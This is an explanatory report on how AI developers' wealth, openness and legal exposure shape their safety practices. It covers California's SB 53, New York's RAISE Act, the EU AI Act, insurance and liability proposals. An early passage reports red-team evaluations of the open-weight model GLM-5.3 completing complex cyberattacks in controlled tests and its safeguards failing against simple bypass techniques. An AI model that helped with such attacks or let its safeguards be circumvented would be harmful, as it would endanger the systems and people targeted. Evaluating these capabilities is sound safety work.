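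Testers with no stake in Anthropic's sales confirmed much of what it reported about GLM-5.3's abilities. CAISI had already rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks, according to Fasano and colleagues. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security firm Irregular, which has also tested models for Anthropic and OpenAI, reported that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex attacks at least once. This was Irregular's best recorded result for an openly available model, but it was still behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

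Some observers had thought the alarm exaggerated. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, pointed out that Kimi K3, a different model, had never achieved the most severe outcome in the British and American tests. The later tests of GLM-5.3 itself are better evidence about that model. They show a real advance, although the model never completed ten of the 13 attacks.

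Anthropic's comparison of safeguards deserves more caution than its findings on ability, because Anthropic chose the attacks and was comparing a competitor's product with its own. Hosted access also allows protections that downloaded weights do not, so part of the gap comes from Z.ai's decision to publish the weights and would have remained however hard it worked on safeguards. Still, a failure rate of at least 64% against simple techniques suggests that two weeks of strengthening the safeguards achieved little.

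Anthropic's handling of a similar model, Claude Mythos Preview, fits the prediction for a rich frontier lab. In April 2026 it gave the model only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. GLM-5.3 reached the public less than five months later. Anthropic gave up sales to give defenders that head start, though the programme also brought it publicity and close ties with large organisations.

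### Why incentives are hard to isolate

No calculation with the nine companies in the AI Safety Index can separate the effect of wealth from the effect of openness. Alphabet, Meta, Alibaba, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had the most money or the richest backers, and their average score was 1.63. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral averaged 0.56. Those three were also the companies that usually published the weights of their best models, because Meta and Alibaba were keeping their strongest models closed when the institute gathered its evidence. The gap of about 1.1 points could therefore come from wealth, openness or both.

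Dividing the companies by country gives nearly the same result. The five American companies averaged 1.78 and the other four averaged 0.64. Comparing companies within one country removes some of the confounding but leaves very few cases. In China, Alibaba, a rich company, scored higher than DeepSeek but no higher than Z.ai. In the United States, scores ranged from 0.65 to 2.66 among companies that could all raise billions of dollars.

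Differences in capability could also explain differences in testing, because the companies with the strongest models also have the most dangerous ones and so have more to test for. Mistral, for example, may publish fewer tests partly because its models are weaker. A company with a small stake and a very capable model would be a better test of the theory, but few exist because training such a model is so expensive.

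Government pressure can also look like voluntary caution by a rich lab protecting its stake. OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners before opening it to the public on 9 July 2026. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited the preview at the American government's request, so that officials could assess the model. Regulation doesn't explain everything either, since Mistral came last even though the European Union has some of the most detailed AI rules in the world.

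Most of these comparisons also measure what companies publish. A company with good lawyers and a large communications team can write a better policy than a smaller company without being more careful. The index's experts could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement, and they noted that OpenAI's leaders could overrule the company's safety advisers. Outsiders rarely see such details, which determine what happens when a test goes badly.

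Researchers have hardly compared the other three kinds of developer. Epoch AI's survey found few documented safeguards in specialised biological models, as predicted for academics, but most of those models probably needed none. No comparison cited here grades the government labs in Abu Dhabi or Shanghai, or non-profits such as Ai2 and EleutherAI, so the predictions for them rest on individual cases. Thinking Machines is also missing from the index, but its thorough tests of Inkling show that a young company with a large valuation can be careful.

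Boomhower could measure the effect of bankruptcy protection on Texas oil producers because the state changed the rules for thousands of firms on dates they did not choose. There are far fewer AI developers, and they have not been through a similar rule change. Researchers could instead follow individual companies as their finances change. DeepSeek's reported funding round is one opportunity to do this, although other things changed at the same time.

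## Do laws and insurance reach the developers that self-interest misses?

A developer with little to lose will take more care only if someone else changes its incentives. Lawmakers can order developers to test their models, or make sure that developers can pay for any harm they cause. So far, lawmakers have written their strictest rules mostly for the largest companies.

### Rules in California, New York and Illinois

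California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a general-purpose model. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other major changes the developer makes to an existing model. The law reserves its heaviest duties for "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

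Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model. The act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage. Smaller developers above the computing threshold must publish basic facts such as the model's intended uses, report critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the act's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large developers.

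The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the bill's approach "very light-touch". In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. The law also lets each company decide what its framework promises, so a company can comply by promising little. It mainly makes voluntary promises enforceable and requires a company to explain publicly when it weakens them.

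Counting affiliates' revenue stops a rich company from avoiding the heavier duties by moving a risky model into a small subsidiary, as some companies in hazardous industries did with their risky operations, but the company could still leave the release to an independent partner. The revenue test also misses companies with valuable prospects but few sales. For example, Thinking Machines was worth about $12 billion before it released a model of its own, yet it would have counted as small.

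New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. Large developers must also register and share the cost of the office that oversees them. In November the state attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

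The New York law exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state, but SB 53 does not, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes. The New York law also defines a "person" to include only nongovernmental organisations, so it seems not to cover a lab that is part of a foreign government, like Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute.

Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin in 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement but dropped it after months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). An audit makes it harder for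 a company to ignore its own framework but doesn't strengthen a weak one.

### The EU AI Act and its exemptions

The European Union's AI Act has no revenue threshold and covers foreign developers that place a general-purpose model on the European market. Their duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". Its developer must then evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can also impose these duties on developers of models trained with less computation.

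Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to a guide to the Act by SAIG. The €15 million maximum applies to any company with turnover below €500 million, so a startup with €30 million in annual revenue could be fined half of that. A startup that has run out of money may still ignore the threat of a fine. The Commission can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. This hurts any developer that wants European customers, even one with little money, but withdrawal works poorly for open-weight models.

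The Act treats open-source models more leniently, but Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) stresses that the exemption is narrow. Open-source developers don't have to keep technical documentation or give information to companies that build on their models. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. According to European Commission (2025) guidance, companies that build on a model need documentation to understand it and meet their own obligations. Waiving the documentation therefore affects these companies more directly than it affects strangers whom a criminal might harm with the model.

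To qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights under a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute the model, according to the legal text in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max probably doesn't qualify, because some large users need a separate licence. Models with systemic risk don't qualify, however open they are.

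The Act also exempts some research. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, one exemption covers models only until their developers place them on the market. Another covers models that developers build and use solely for scientific research. A university that publishes weights may therefore lose its protection if it supplies them "in the course of a commercial activity". Commercial activity can include supplying free products, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), but it probably doesn't include a volunteer uploading a model as a hobby.

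Firms that adapt other companies' models are also mostly exempt from a developer's legal duties. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, such a firm generally takes on those duties only if its changes used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model.

### Whom the thresholds miss

A common rule of thumb puts the computing needed for training at six operations for each weight in use and each token of data. By that estimate, several important open-weight models fell below both thresholds:

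| Model | Estimated operations | Share of the California and New York threshold | Share of the EU systemic-risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 (largest version) | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 2% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3% | 33% |
| Apertus (largest version) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 6% | 63% |

DeepSeek built R1, the model that alarmed Washington in January 2025, by training V3 further. Newer open-weight models probably took more computing power to train, and some may exceed the European threshold. Evo 2 would fall outside these laws even if it were much larger, because it models DNA and is not general-purpose.

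The laws treat the five kinds of developer as follows:

| Kind | California | New York, from January 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-capitalised frontier company | Full duties and penalties | Full duties and penalties | Full duties for models with systemic risk |
| Young company with little to lose | Basic duties above the computing threshold, without civil penalties | As in California | Full duties for models with systemic risk, lighter ones for other general-purpose models |
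| Academic group | No exemption, but models are usually too small | Exempt for research at the state's own universities | Often exempt, at least until release |
| State-linked lab | Companies may be covered, but penalties are hard to collect abroad | Government bodies seem to fall outside | Covered if it supplies the European market |
| Organisation committed to openness | Same thresholds as for closed models | Same thresholds as for closed models | Fewer documentation duties unless the model has systemic risk |

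In the American states, these laws mostly bind developers that already have reason to be careful. Full duties apply only to companies with high revenue, which also tend to have more to lose. But such companies can still be careless. Experts found that xAI had no procedure connecting its danger thresholds to its release decisions, although it had access to enormous wealth. SB 53 requires every large developer to describe how it reviews its risk assessments before deciding on a release, which could be a real change for a rich but careless company.

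The strictest duties in European law depend on computing power rather than revenue, so they could reach Mistral or DeepSeek. But they would miss a small developer whose model became dangerous through a modest amount of extra training.

Congress might replace the state rules. A Senate draft in September 2026 would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The government could block a release even if the developer couldn't pay damages. This could help with the developers that existing laws miss, if the final bill covered them and officials learned of a dangerous model before its weights were public.

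### The case for exempting small developers

A safety framework takes much the same work whether a company is large or small. If compliance cost $2 million a year, that would be 20% of revenue for a company earning $10 million, but 0.004% for one earning $50 billion. Strict rules for everyone could leave the largest companies with fewer competitors. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025) attributes the Act's open-source exemptions to the value of open source for research, innovation and economic growth.

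Weaker models are also generally less dangerous. Most of the biological models in Epoch AI's survey probably needed no safeguards, and an inspector who spent a week on each would have less time for the few that did. California's legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but acknowledged in the same act that these companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future and require further legislation.

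These are good reasons to exempt weak models from expensive duties, but revenue is a poor guide to what a model can do. Computing power is a better one, though developers keep finding ways to get more ability from less of it. Friedman (2025) warns in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that a fixed threshold can soon miss dangerous models for this reason. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definitions. The department cannot change them itself, and its instructions are to keep the "large" category for "well-resourced" developers (California Department of Technology, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*), so a poor developer with a very dangerous model would still avoid the full duties.

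Cost is also a weak argument against lighter duties. A two-page risk assessment costs far less than an audited framework, and a team that cannot spare a few days to consider misuse may not be ready to publish a powerful model.

### How the definition of "open source" changes release decisions

Exemptions for open models can affect whether a company publishes its weights. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) studied this using two hypothetical companies. One owns a general-purpose AI model and decides how open to make it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other adapts the model for a particular use, and the two share the revenue. A regulator counts the model as open source if its openness reaches a threshold *θ*. Otherwise, the owner pays a regulatory cost *p*.

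The owner is indifferent between keeping the model closed and opening it just enough to qualify when

*p* = *θ*(*δ* + *α*₀/*α*₁ − *ε* − *c*)*α*₁.

Here *α*₀ is the model's original performance, *α*₁ is its performance after adaptation, and *δ* is the owner's share of the revenue if the model stays closed. Publishing also costs money, for example for documentation and safety work, and Qiu and colleagues assume that this cost grows with *α*₀. In return, the owner gains reputation (*ε*) and avoids the cost (*c*) of running the model for users.

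Suppose adaptation adds nothing, so *α*₀ and *α*₁ are both 1, and *δ* is 0.5, *ε* is 0.15 and *c* is 0.01. If the regulator sets the threshold at 0.5, the owner opens the model only if staying closed would cost it more than 0.67. A threshold of 1, which requires complete openness, doubles that figure to 1.34. If the AI model performs five times as well, both figures are five times as high, because the owner has more revenue to lose and more work to do before publishing.

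A demanding definition of openness with a small penalty may therefore achieve nothing, because the owner can keep its model closed and treat the penalty as a business expense. If the definition is too demanding and the penalty is too high, the owner may not release the model at all. Qiu and colleagues found that for weaker AI models, a moderate rule could benefit both the owner and the company that adapts its model, because openness lets the adapter improve the model. For stronger models, a rule that succeeds mainly moves money from the owner to the adapter. They recommend penalties that rise with the model's performance.

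Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis treats openness as generally good and leaves out the safety risks. Their result also raises a concern about release caution, because regulators who excused open models from safety tests would reward a company for making an irreversible release with less testing. The EU avoids this for the most capable models, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* classes as having systemic risk, by applying the additional duties to them whether they are open or closed.

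### Minimum assets and compulsory insurance

A government could instead require developers to own enough to pay for the harm they might cause. In the earlier example of a release that could do $10 billion of harm, a developer with at least $10 billion spends the efficient $46 million on care. Requiring $10 billion in assets would therefore leave only developers that take full care. But it would also shut out a startup with $50 million whose release would bring $300 million of gains, far more than the $66 million that care and the remaining harm would cost. Shavell made the same objection in 2005. The requirement would also stop most academic groups, unless universities guaranteed their researchers' releases.

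Compulsory insurance offers poorer developers a way to release models. If an insurer can see how much care a developer takes, a fair premium in the example falls from $200 million with no care to $20 million with full care. Spending $46 million on full care therefore saves the startup $180 million in premiums. It takes full care if investors will pay the $66 million total for care and insurance, and cannot release the model if they refuse.

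Insurance can make developers less careful if the insurer cannot observe how much care they take. The insurer then has to charge everyone the same, so a fully insured developer saves nothing by testing. A developer with $5 billion, which would have spent $32 million on care without insurance, would now spend nothing. Economists call this reduction in care moral hazard. Insurers can limit it by inspecting customers, refusing to cover careless ones, and leaving part of each loss for the customer to pay. Texas's bonding law benefited because insurers charged more to oil producers with poor safety records. AI insurers have much less history to use in setting prices.

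Trout recommends a narrow insurance mandate for frontier AI. A single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers it insures, would cover a few major companies for the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. The law would forbid pure captives, insurers that a company sets up to insure only itself. An insurer with few customers could study each one closely. But this mandate would leave out the small companies for which insolvency matters most, along with academic groups and volunteers.

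Commercial insurers have been trying to reduce their exposure to AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to approve policies that excluded AI-related claims, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, but they show how uncertain insurers are about the risk. If a law required developers to buy insurance that nobody sold, it would in effect ban their releases.

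### Shared liability and government indemnity

Friedman proposes that when one frontier company causes more harm than it can pay for, the others cover the rest, in shares that reflect how risky each is. American states already require insurers to support a failed insurer's customers in a similar way.

If a disaster costs $1 trillion and the company responsible can pay $200 billion, a rival liable for a quarter of the remaining $800 billion would owe $200 billion. Cutting the chance of the disaster by 0.1 percentage points would save the rival $200 million on average, so it would have reason to share safety tools or demand outside audits. Friedman suggests an explicit antitrust exemption so that companies could agree on such measures without legal doubt.

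The company that causes the disaster loses no more than before, because it already stood to lose everything it had. It becomes more careful only if its rivals pressure it. If the others began paying before it ran out of money, it would have even less to lose. Friedman would limit this problem by making the company repay the others over time or by charging riskier companies a larger share of the damages. But his suggested measures of risk include computing power, the number of weights and AI revenue, which measure a company's size better than its care. The scheme also depends on courts finding companies liable.

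Even the whole industry might be unable to pay for the worst disasters. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government cover developers' liability and charge them a fee before each large training run. Developers would have to participate above a threshold of computing power, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Because the developer pays in advance, the fee affects its decision even if nobody could compensate the victims afterwards. For example, a company with $50 million that faced a $200 million fee for a risky model would either reduce the risk or not train the model.

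The government would set the fee by surveying experts, including the developers. Respondents would earn more for answers that turned out to be more common than people had predicted. This method can reward honesty even when nobody can check the answers. Since developers gain by understating the risk, the government could ignore a company's answers when setting that company's fee. Trout would spend the money on safety research, and the government would contribute more to projects that several developers chose to support.

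Trout notes that the American government once based its fees for indemnifying nuclear plants on their maximum power output, which gave operators no reason to run them more carefully. A fee for AI developers based mainly on computing power would have a similar fault. Unless the government took release plans into account, a developer would also pay the same for a model kept behind a monitored service as for one whose weights anyone can download.

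Few of these remedies would reach the developers with the least to lose:

| Remedy | What changes for a developer it covers | Academic group | Foreign state lab | Anonymous volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum assets | It must own enough to pay or give up the release | Covered by a broad rule, which would stop most releases | Only if it needs local permission | No |
| Compulsory insurance | Care lowers its premium, if insurers can observe it | Only under a broad mandate | Only if it does local business | No |
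| Friedman's shared liability | It pays for part of its rivals' disasters | No | Hardly, without local assets | No |
| Trout's government indemnity | It pays for risk before training | Only for very large models | Only with its government's cooperation | No |

Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, is optimistic about liability overall but accepts that damages are hard to collect from foreign developers. Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments. Such treaties would help with private companies more than with state labs, because officials respond more to politics than to the prospect of damages.

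Weil would also let courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that came close to an uninsurable disaster. This could make a rich company take huge risks seriously before a disaster happens. Trout objects that courts would struggle to estimate how closely a small accident was related to a much larger risk. Even if courts could do this, punitive damages would not deter a developer that cannot pay ordinary damages.

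### Controls on hosting, computing and purchases

A developer with nothing to lose may still want users, a reputation or sales. Companies that control access to these can influence the developer regardless of how much money it has. For example, a hosting platform could refuse to list powerful models that lack a risk assessment. An anonymous volunteer who wanted many downloads would then have a reason to write one.

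In May 2025 Civitai, a site where people share altered image models, banned those that imitated real people after pressure from payment companies. That July the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. A ban on one site makes models harder to find, but it works much better if the other large sites adopt it too. State-linked labs and rich companies can also avoid such bans by hosting their own files.

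Cloud companies could act before training begins. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. A year later Donald Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the reports. Such checks could reach a young company that rents thousands of chips, but not a state lab with its own supercomputer. A volunteer who strips the safeguards from a downloaded model would also be hard to spot, because the work needs so little computing power that it looks like ordinary use.

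Buyers can influence developers too. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, as The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They named Airbnb and DoorDash among the American companies that had adopted such models, and warned that removing the models later would take years. A purchasing ban can reduce what a foreign developer gains from a release, even if no court can make the developer pay damages.

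The proposed ban depends on a model's country of origin, so a Chinese developer could not avoid it by testing more thoroughly. It would not stop criminals from downloading the weights either. If governments and large companies instead bought models from any developer that had passed independent safety tests, Moonshot would have a commercial reason to improve its safeguards.
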